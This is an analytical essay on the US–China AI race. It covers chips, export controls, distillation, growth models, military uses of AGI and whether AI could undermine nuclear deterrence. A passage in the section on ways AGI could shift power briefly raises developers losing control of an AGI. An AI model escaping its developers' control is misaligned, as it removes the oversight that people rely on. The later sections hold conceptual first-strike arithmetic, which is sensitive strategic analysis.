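The gap between the best American and Chinese systems is probably somewhat larger than the gap between their public models. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, people praised it for matching Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on its own. But Anthropic already had stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the Trump administration was still debating how the company should release them. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and nobody outside those companies knows how good they are. American companies have more reason to wait before releasing theirs, though, because governments worry about what their strongest models could do. The unreleased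 systems matter most if AI is to take over AI research.

A lag of this size would leave room for the three-month pause that a careful leader might want, but Washington might still not feel safe enough to take one. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. They seemed to assume that a larger lead was always better.

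### How knowledge reaches the follower

China has stayed this close with far fewer chips because the follower doesn't have to discover everything for itself.

Chinese researchers can read a published paper on the day it appears, and they may need a few months to turn it into a working model. But American companies now publish much less of what would help them. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems. The most valuable methods have also moved from pretraining, which uses internet text that anyone can collect, to post-training, which companies keep more secret. Post-training uses specialised data and exercises to teach a model to reason or use tools. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Qian cites, expected it to take 55 per cent of OpenAI's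 and Anthropic's computing by late 2026, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024.

The release of o1 showed that secrecy has limits. China also produces new research, including 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. If American and Chinese companies both stopped publishing, each side would lose access to the other's new research.

Researchers can learn even more from open-weight models than from papers, because they can study how the models work. But Chinese companies learn little about the American frontier this way, since the strongest American models are closed. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140 on Epoch's index, below the 145 that Alibaba's open Qwen3 had already reached. OpenAI's closed GPT-5, released the same week, scored 150. Open weights mostly help Chinese companies learn from each other, and they let American companies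 study Chinese methods for free. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models that developers have derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. In her account, each new user helps improve the models, which then attract more users.

Distillation is a more direct route to a closed model's abilities. A company can start as soon as the stronger model is on sale, and it benefits from the leader's expensive post-training without learning how it was done. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but he doesn't think this explains most of K3's quality. He puts K3 at least four months behind the frontier, and probably six, with a smaller gap in post-training than in pretraining, as one would expect if distillation had helped. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

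Distillation could also help explain why K3 is so much better at building websites than at hacking. Public versions of American models have safeguards against cyberattacks, so they produce few good examples of attacks to copy. This is only a guess, and Moonshot might just have put more effort into code that customers pay for.

American companies can make distillation harder by banning suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic described new defences in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is having to deal with such obstacles. Keeping a model off the market would block distillation completely, but the company would lose revenue. Gradient Flow argues that relying on distillation limits how good a Chinese model can become, though this is too strong if the company goes on to train the model in other ways. Distillation helps China stay close to the US,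 but a company can't take the lead by copying.

Hiring can immediately transfer knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which promising ideas failed. The best-known returnees to China include Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent. They are exceptions so far. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to Qian. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments.

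Fortune (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, although more still arrive than leave. If fewer young Chinese researchers go to America, China won't need to attract as many back.

Theft of a model's weights would erase the American lead at once if the thief had enough chips to run the model. Good security could prevent the theft. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a single large hard drive, and some frontier models may not be much bigger. A thief might even get an unreleased model, but would not learn how to train the next one.

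### More capability from fewer chips

Chinese companies also need less computing to reach a given level. Epoch's estimates for 2025 show how large the difference can be.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 33 | 141.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | China | May 2025 | 4.0 | 141.8 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
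| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 15 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the training compute, a saving of nearly 90%. Being later explains only part of this saving. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, three months should save about 25%. Even a tenfold yearly improvement would save less than 50%.

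The rest could come from DeepSeek's own discoveries, from distillation or from mistakes in the estimates. A company that distils a model also benefits from the computing that trained the original, which isn't counted in the company's own total. Epoch calls its figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative.

A shortage of chips gives companies a strong reason to get more out of the ones they have. Moonshot claims that changes to K3's design made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning extra computing and data into capability, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* reports. But Moonshot benefits most from a more efficient method if it can keep the method secret. If it publishes the method, an American company with ten times as many chips can use it on all of them.

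Epoch AI asks whether efficiency could let labs without frontier-level compute overtake those that have it. So far, efficiency has kept the labs with less compute close behind, but every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American.

### How much computing each country has

Computing hardware is the main thing that could widen the gap, because a company can't download more chips.

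By the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the combined power of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip from 2022, according to Stanford HAI. Kahl estimated the American share of high-end computing at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. If those shares applied to all AI chips, the United States would have the equivalent of about 13 million H100s and China about 2.6 million. World capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If American capacity grew at the same rate, American companies would add as much computing as China owns about every two months.

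Private investment in AI was even more lopsided in 2025, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out state money, which matters more in China. The gap between the largest training runs is similar, with Grok 4 using about 33 times as much computing as Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese run in the table. Yet Grok 4 scored only 2 points higher, so a lead in computing doesn't automatically produce a lead in capability.

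China's own chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 35 quadrillion in dense workloads. Matching one Rubin on that measure would take 17 or 18 of Huawei's chips, even if they worked together perfectly. But Rubin's memory is only about five times as fast. Running a model often depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, so Huawei's chips are less of a handicap for serving customers than for training.

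China could try to make up for weak chips by using more of them, but it has trouble producing enough. Epoch AI names two bottlenecks, manufacturing and software. American controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of producing chips on the scale that frontier models require. SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, has to print them with older lithography machines, which takes more steps. Developers have also used Nvidia's CUDA software for years, while the software for Chinese chips has more bugs and poorer documentation. DeepSeek is now moving its code to CANN, Huawei's alternative to CUDA, and each company that switches should make it easier for the next. Epoch still expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

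### What the export controls have done

Chinese companies got around the 2022 chip restrictions by buying smuggled Nvidia chips and by legally renting chips in other Asian countries. Recently, B300 chips, which Nvidia is barred from selling to China, turned up in a data centre used by the state company China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

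Washington then relaxed the rules on direct sales. After Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow exports of the H200 chip, the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. Sellers had to get the chips tested in the United States, pay a 25 per cent tariff and ship China at most half as many as they shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

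By May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to a congressional report described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the approved chips would have raised China's estimated total of 2.6 million H100 equivalents by a third, and the full request would have more than doubled it.

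Few of the H200s reached China because Beijing limited imports. Around 600,000 got stuck in Hong Kong, and several big internet companies received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping the chips, without explaining why. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he didn't expect the policy to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. At the end of November 2026, the US government allowed the sales, but Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and China had mostly refused to let them in.

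Renting had become the more important channel, and on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close it. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a China-based company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips among them. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

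Under the limit, a Chinese company could still rent enough chips for useful experiments or a modest model. By a rough calculation, 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, training Kimi K2 Thinking would take five and a half months, and training GPT-5 would take seven years. To train a frontier model, the company would have to own the chips, evade the rule or rent from several unconnected operators, which makes large training runs much harder.

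The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies thinks the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's licensed sales to China brought in only $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. In an early sign that Chinese companies have felt the change, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has reportedly delayed new models because it can get fewer chips, while data centres elsewhere in Asia have spare capacity. However, one company's delays are weak evidence about the national gap, and any effect will take several months to appear in benchmarks.

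### Whether the controls preserve the lead

Supporters of the controls point out that Chinese companies want the chips. They argue that if a shortage is holding back these companies' experiments, selling them millions more chips would help them catch up. Mowshowitz thinks it is absurd to respond to better Chinese models by selling China the computing power to train even better ones.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He worried that export controls would help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei instead, and their engineers improve Huawei's software. In time China would have a complete alternative to Nvidia that Washington couldn't restrict,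 and might sell it to other countries.

Lea questions whether the controls work at all, because the gap is narrow on some benchmarks. But a steady gap doesn't show that they have failed, since China might have caught up without them. Chinese companies also rented and smuggled chips throughout the period, so their progress is partly due to how badly the controls worked and doesn't show that chips matter little. Tighter controls might have forced the companies to rely even more on efficient methods and distillation.

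Beijing's refusal of most of the H200s is stronger evidence, and it weakens Huang's case. China's government evidently wants self-sufficiency whether or not America sells, so selling more chips might help Chinese AI companies in the short run without keeping them dependent on Nvidia for long. Huang could reply that Beijing learned from the original controls not to rely on American suppliers. He may be right, but lifting the controls now wouldn't change Beijing's mind.

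The case for restricting chip sales to China depends largely on how soon AGI arrives. The benefits come first, while China still needs foreign chips, and the drawback comes later, when Huawei has used a protected market to improve. Someone who expects AGI within three years should therefore care mostly about the benefits, but creating a competitor to Nvidia should be a bigger worry for someone who expects it in 2045. Controls on chipmaking machines are easier to defend on either view because they also slow China's development of its own chips.

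### Electricity

China's clearest advantage in computing is its supply of electricity, which data centres need in large amounts. It generates about twice as much as the United States. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI data centres could draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state at peak demand. In the United States, a company with enough money and chips may still have to wait for a grid connection or fight local opposition to a new site.

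Qian argues that China's electricity supply won't help it much at the frontier. Industry uses almost two thirds of Chinese electricity, so the national total overstates what is available for AI. More importantly, cheap electricity can't replace the processors that SMIC is unable to make, though it does let Chinese companies run less efficient ones at a tolerable cost.

This argument is convincing as long as chips are scarcer than electricity in China. It would be weaker if Huawei solved its production problems while American companies were still waiting for power. China, which has more electricity, could then build data centres faster than the United States and might end up with more computing power. That could take many years, and by then a small lead in AI might have become decisive or worthless.

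## Whether building AGI first would make a country dominant

A country that built AGI six to eight months before its rival would still have to put it to use. Jacob Stokes's CNAS report takes AGI's arrival as given and treats its use as the uncertain part. He thinks AGI would bring wealth and influence only if it could do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that turning its abilities into power might sometimes be unworkable.

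### From a working model to national power

Suppose an American AGI designs a better anti-ship missile in a week. Engineers still have to build and test prototypes, Congress has to fund the work, the manufacturer needs rocket motors and machine tools, and sailors have to learn to use the weapon. If design normally takes two years of a ten-year programme, cutting that to a week still leaves about eight years. AGI could shorten the other stages too, by simulating tests or planning the factory, but officials, suppliers and machines can't all work as fast as it does.

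The supply of chips would also limit how much work AGI could do at first. If an AGI needed one Nvidia H100 to do a skilled person's work, and ran 168 hours a week instead of 40, the 13 million or so H100 equivalents that America had at the end of 2025 could do the work of about 55 million people, and China's 2.6 million could do the work of 11 million. If it needed ten H100s, the American figure would fall to 5.5 million, about 3 per cent of the country's labour force. These numbers assume that the chips do nothing else, so a government that used some of them for AI research to widen its technical lead would have less AGI for its economy and army.

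### Five ways AGI could shift power

Stokes proposes five ways AGI could change the balance between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and downstream political effects. He expects all of them to work in complicated ways and to have limits.

AGI gives a country more workers, and their extra output pays for more chips, machines and weapons. But a country doesn't need the best model to grow. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the United States and China won't necessarily gain the most from AI just because they have the most advanced models.

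If most of the world got its answers from one country's AI, that country could influence what people believe. Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that this influence could go very far, arguing that no message, however well written, would persuade officials, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. People who suspected they were seeing AGI propaganda might become more nationalist.

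AGI could also plan military operations, act faster than human commanders and design new weapons, but the country would still have to build the weapons, and the enemy would adapt.

The last two mechanisms could weaken the country that builds AGI first. Developers might lose control of the AGI, and this risk grows with the advantage they hope to gain from it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone assumes that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make manufacturing, alliances and logistics irrelevant. Mass unemployment could also divide the leading country while its rival was still preparing for it. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, at home and abroad.

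### How one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes how the leading country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until its economy was far larger than everyone else's. He calls the argument speculative.

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history. With AGI, their growth might accelerate, as software's does when r is above 1, because a country could use its output to make more labour. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. In his equation, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), a larger economy grows faster. Suppose one country's economy starts 10 per cent larger than another's, and k is such that the larger economy's output would become infinite after 20 years. The larger economy would be 20 per cent bigger than the other after ten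 years and three times as big after 19.

Trade changes this, because countries that trade freely grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it cut itself off, the other three quarters could outgrow it. To avoid this, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the US could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the US to about 70 per cent. He presumably means an eightfold rise in the ratio of US output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, since eight times a quarter is more than the whole world's output. But Britain's rise took generations. A bloc of the US and its allies would be quicker, because it already produces more than half.

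No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. The US, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of world output, and it could use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms. The leader might accept a few bad years in exchange for permanent dominance, or it could decouple gradually.

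He takes the spread of technology more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. A rival can distil an AI that is for sale and reverse-engineer a robot. American companies would also want to sell abroad, since most of the world's workers and factories are there. An American AGI might tell workers in German factories how to make better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban profitable sales and risk losing the customers to Chinese companies.

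Countries don't automatically copy new technology, though. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* reports that Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. China is much better at copying than Mali because it has its own factories, engineers and near-frontier AI models.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks leaks would mostly stop once AIs did the research, because no humans would know the secrets. The commenter argues that even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or imposed a strong embargo. This is plausible for algorithms that never leave a data centre, but a country would need more than secrets to grow rich, and its rivals could still study whatever it sold.

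Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if a well-coordinated effort stopped technology from spreading. He thinks a US-led bloc that extends today's chip controls is the most likely to attempt this, though a group that seized power in a coup might also try. Members of the bloc might hesitate to take part, since a majority of them could later withhold technology from the others and outgrow them too, but a shared ideology might reassure them.

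The leader could make its position permanent by taking resources in space, where far more energy is available. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of the world's output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources, and other countries would have strong reasons to stop it.

### Two economies that start equal

The US and Chinese economies are close enough in size to treat as equal. If the leader's growth advantage is g, its economy will be e^(gt) times the size of its rival's after t years, and twice the size after ln 2/g years. The last column of the table shows how much larger the leader would end up if the rival matched its growth rate after eight months.

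| Growth advantage, in percentage points a year | Twice as large | Ten times | A hundred times | After an eight-month advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 18 years | 61 years | 121 years | 3% larger |
| 10 | 7 years | 23 years | 46 years | 7% larger |
| 30 | 2.3 years | 7.7 years | 15 years | 22% larger |
| 69 | 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 59% larger |

RAND researchers give the smallest figure. They modelled the years to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. The largest figure has the leader's economy doubling every year while the rival's doesn't grow. Davidson estimates that physical capital could double about once a year soon after AGI, and perhaps faster after an intelligence explosion.

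An eight-month lead wouldn't make either country dominant in any of these cases. Even with a 30-point advantage in growth, the leader would need to keep its rival growing more slowly for more than two years just to become twice as large. Accelerating growth would make the same lead matter more, as it does with software.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models when such a gap closes and when it keeps growing. Its two blocs differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income buys hardware. But the follower copies the leader, and hardware shortages slow the spread of AI. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, varying the strength of each effect.

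The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs. The leader became at least 100 times as rich as its rival within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. To get that far ahead, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year, if growth compounds annually. In the remaining runs, the gap was still growing, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

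The shares shouldn't be read as probabilities, because they depend on Sytsma's assumptions about how often an intelligence explosion occurs. One was present in 96 per cent of the hundredfold cases. He let the effect of an AI lead on its own growth vary from −0.3 to 0.5 a year, with every value equally likely, and counted anything above zero as an explosion, so five eighths of the runs had one from the start. More usefully, some gaps reached a hundredfold without an explosion, because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware.

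### What the rival would do meanwhile

The country that came second would have many ways to respond. Stokes advises the US government to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, and Beijing could prepare to do the same. The second country could also buy the leader's products through other countries, move its chips from consumer services to research, or offer other countries better trade terms. At worst, it might attack before the gap grew too large.

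Sytsma tested what happens if the follower starts restricting the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure once the leader is five times as rich. Strong restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases that would otherwise have reached one without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. Acting earlier usually worked better. Real followers might do worse than those in the model, since a country five times poorer may have little left that the leader needs.

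A follower can also spend a larger share of its output on weapons. If the leader spends 3 per cent of its output on defence and has twice the follower's output, the follower can match it by spending 6 per cent. The Soviet Union did something like this for decades. If the leader had ten times the output, the follower would need to spend 30 per cent, which few countries have sustained outside a major war. Even then, it might only need enough weapons to deter an attack. Sytsma himself says that an overwhelming economic advantage isn't the same as the power to compel anyone.

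### What AGI would add in war

Weisiger expects AGI to bring real military advantages but thinks people overestimate them. AGI might make better decisions than human commanders, but a capable enemy learns to be unpredictable. Even a perfectly intelligent goalkeeper can't save every penalty from a striker who picks a side at random. Brilliant plans are also often gambles, so even the best plan AGI could find might fail. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 defeated France, but if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army.

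Unpredictability helps most when armies are roughly equal. It helps much less against an enemy with five times as many drones, an advantage AGI might provide by speeding up production.

Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to outperform people in cyberwar. But governments keep some critical systems off the internet, and he sees no reliable way for an AGI to get around that. The Stuxnet worm did reach Iranian centrifuges that weren't connected to the internet, but a government planning to disable an entire country couldn't count on repeating that everywhere at once.

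AGI could also act faster, for example by directing drone swarms that overwhelm local defences. Weisiger counters that in Ukraine, drones led both sides to invest in jamming and nets. Advanced armies have so much firepower that no system survives for long when they fight each other, so the side with AGI would need a constant supply of replacements. Its factories' production speed would limit what its superior software could achieve. He adds that much of the benefit of speed will come from AI well below AGI, which a rival could also have.

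He is less convincing about weapons nobody has thought of yet. In his examples, armies adapted to weapons they had seen, and adaptation takes time. If AGI produced new weapons faster than a rival could develop defences, the rival might lose before it adapted. But the leader would have to build the weapons in large numbers before the rival noticed or copied them, which is difficult with an eight-month lead.

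### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, across their economies. He opposes the view that countries rise by dominating the newest industry and collecting its profits. Ding thinks it matters more to have enough ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to many industries, which usually takes decades.

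Ding uses three industrial revolutions as evidence. In the first, Britain pulled ahead because its many skilled mechanics spread iron machinery through industry, although France had excellent scientists. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy by using machine tools in one industry after another, helped by broad training in mechanical engineering. In the 1980s, Japan seemed about to overtake the United States because it dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because it trained more software engineers and used computers more widely.

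Three cases can't settle the matter, and each has other explanations. Britain had cheap coal, the United States had a huge domestic market, and Japan's property and stock bubble burst. Still, across them, the country that led the high-profile new industry, or the science behind it, wasn't always the one that gained most. According to an OpenAI paper on international security, general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often influenced the balance of power more than particular weapons.

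If Ding is right, the country that is better at spreading AI has the advantage. Ding's earlier research found that China was better at inventing technology than at spreading it. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, says China is probably better at spreading AI, and cites the more than 100 million people who use ByteDance's Doubao chatbot each day. But a chatbot's popularity is poor evidence that AI has made factories and hospitals more productive.

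The theory might not hold for AGI, because AGI could carry out its own diffusion. Factories needed electrical engineers because an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory around itself. An AGI could study a company's records, rewrite its software, train its staff and do the work of the engineers a country lacks. A country's supply of engineers would then matter much less than its supply of AGI.

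It would still matter who owned the buildings and machines, whether regulators and managers allowed the changes, and how soon companies could replace equipment. An AGI could probably reorganise an insurance company faster than a steelworks. We therefore expect Ding's theory to fail first in office work, where the US is strong, and to hold longer in manufacturing, where China is strong. If AGI spreads itself easily, a slightly worse Chinese AGI would do the same in China, so the first country's advantage in diffusion would last only until the second had a good enough model.

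### The American nuclear monopoly

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and those four years show how useful an advantage of that kind was.

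Building the atomic bomb first mattered a great deal in the Second World War. Japan surrendered within days of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although the Soviet Union had also declared war on it that week. Sam Roggeveen argues in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that the war would surely have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first.

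In peacetime, the nuclear monopoly gained the US much less. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with at the London conference of September 1945, but they conceded almost nothing. In 1946 the US proposed international control of atomic energy, with inspections, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviets refused, even though accepting inspectors seems a modest demand compared with surrender or a new government. They went on to consolidate communist rule in eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia in 1948, and to build their own bomb with the help of spies.

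The bomb probably did help protect western Europe. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, and the Soviets never shot down the planes supplying the city. They lifted the blockade the following May, but that may have been more because the airlift succeeded.

The United States got so little partly because it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. Soviet troops could have overrun much of western Europe in response. Stalin also had little reason to believe that Washington would destroy Soviet cities over who governed Poland. Weisiger doubts that even a reliable monopoly today would let a country win everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons.

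Comparing AGI to America's early nuclear monopoly understates, in some ways, what AGI could do. A bomb can't design a better bomb or make the economy grow, so America's advantage didn't compound. A country with AGI could also make smaller threats, such as disabling a port's computers, which a rival would find easier to believe than a threat to destroy Moscow. If AGI could improve itself, a four-year lead might be worth far more than the four years when only America had the bomb.

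But the leader is unlikely to get four years. The writer Dan Wang, whom Roggeveen quotes, expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American labs achieve superintelligence. In that case, the US would keep its monopoly only if its advantage were decisive immediately.

Both sides would also find it harder to tell who was ahead. American aircraft collected radioactive debris within days of the Soviet nuclear test, but AGI might arrive gradually, with no single event for a rival to detect. *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Quotidiano del Sud, relays Stokes's point that AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because chips, data centres, electricity and software all have civilian uses and so don't prove that a secret programme exists. A country might therefore lose its monopoly without knowing it, or hold an advantage that its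 rival can't see and doesn't believe in.

The biggest difference is that the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons when the United States built the bomb. China already has hundreds, so if the United States built AGI first, it would face a rival that could destroy American cities.

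## Whether AGI could disarm a nuclear rival

As long as each country can answer an attack by destroying the other's cities, neither government can use AGI to force the other to accept something it would fight a nuclear war to avoid. Being far richer doesn't remove this limit. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but still have little power to make it act against its will.

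In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if its army is losing. AGI might make a country much stronger in a conflict without nuclear weapons. But to get its way against a nuclear rival on any issue it liked, the country would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, stop the launch orders, or shoot down the missiles.

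### The forces on each side

China has about 620 nuclear warheads (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*), and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 3,700, with more than 1,700 of them deployed (The News). But *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States, because it has built three large fields of missile silos. It has loaded about 100 of them so far (Arms Control Association, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*). China also has missiles on trucks, in submarines and on some bombers. The United States uses silos, submarines and bombers, but no trucks, because Americans would not have accepted nuclear missiles on their roads.

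China stores nearly all its warheads apart from the launchers, with perhaps 34 on missiles in January 2026. A surprise attack in peacetime would be easier than the number of launchers suggests, because the attacker could aim at the storage sites. But in a long crisis, China could mount the warheads on missiles and move its truck-based launchers out of their bases. It is also developing an early-warning system, which could let it fire its silo missiles before the attacker's warheads landed.

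### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and because seawater blocks radar, navies mostly have to listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining weak clues. A microphone might pick up a faint hum, a magnetic detector might register the steel hull, and a radar satellite might detect a slight wake on the surface. A system that compared readings from thousands of sensors could detect a pattern that human analysts would miss. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, plus others that measure depth with pulses of light. The second kind could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but this method works only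 in clear weather, and submarines can dive deeper than that. Pimpale accepts that satellites would find submarines only some of the time, and that a navy would need underwater drones to follow them continuously. Most of today's underwater drones can't stay out for long or communicate secretly over much distance.

The defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. China's submarines usually stay near its coast, where its own ships and sensors can protect them, and it is refitting them with longer-range missiles. Fearon mentions a suggestion that China could even put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, which no foreign navy can reach. China would find American submarines harder to track, because they sail straight into the open ocean.

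Defenders don't always adapt in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But according to Winter-Levy, it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

### Tracking mobile launchers

AI would probably help most against missiles on trucks. American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training an AI to recognise them. The crews make the launchers hard to find by hiding in tunnels and under bridges, and by moving in short bursts at night or under cloud.

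An attacker that spots a mobile launcher must also hit it before it drives away. Suppose the launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour and a warhead takes 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 30 kilometres. If one warhead destroys launchers within five kilometres, the attacker needs at least 36 warheads to cover the circle. Hitting 100 launchers would take at least 3,600, which is nearly the whole American stockpile. A missile from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away could arrive in about ten minutes, which reduces the number to at least four per launcher. Launchers can't drive everywhere, so these figures exaggerate the area, but they show how strongly the number of warheads depends on flight time.

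Some defences are cheap and don't require AI as good as the attacker's. A missile truck that drives twice as fast has four times the area to hide in. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who wrote about AI and deterrence with Winter-Levy for Foreign Affairs, told 80,000 Hours that a defender could also cover roads with netting or build dummy launchers.

Pimpale argues that very accurate low-yield weapons could reduce the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which might make a government more willing to order one. This is more plausible for strikes on silos, which don't move, than for strikes on missile trucks. A low-yield weapon destroys trucks over a much smaller area than a high-yield one, so the attacker would have to know almost exactly where each truck was when the weapon arrived.

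### How many launchers would survive

Suppose China has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
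| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

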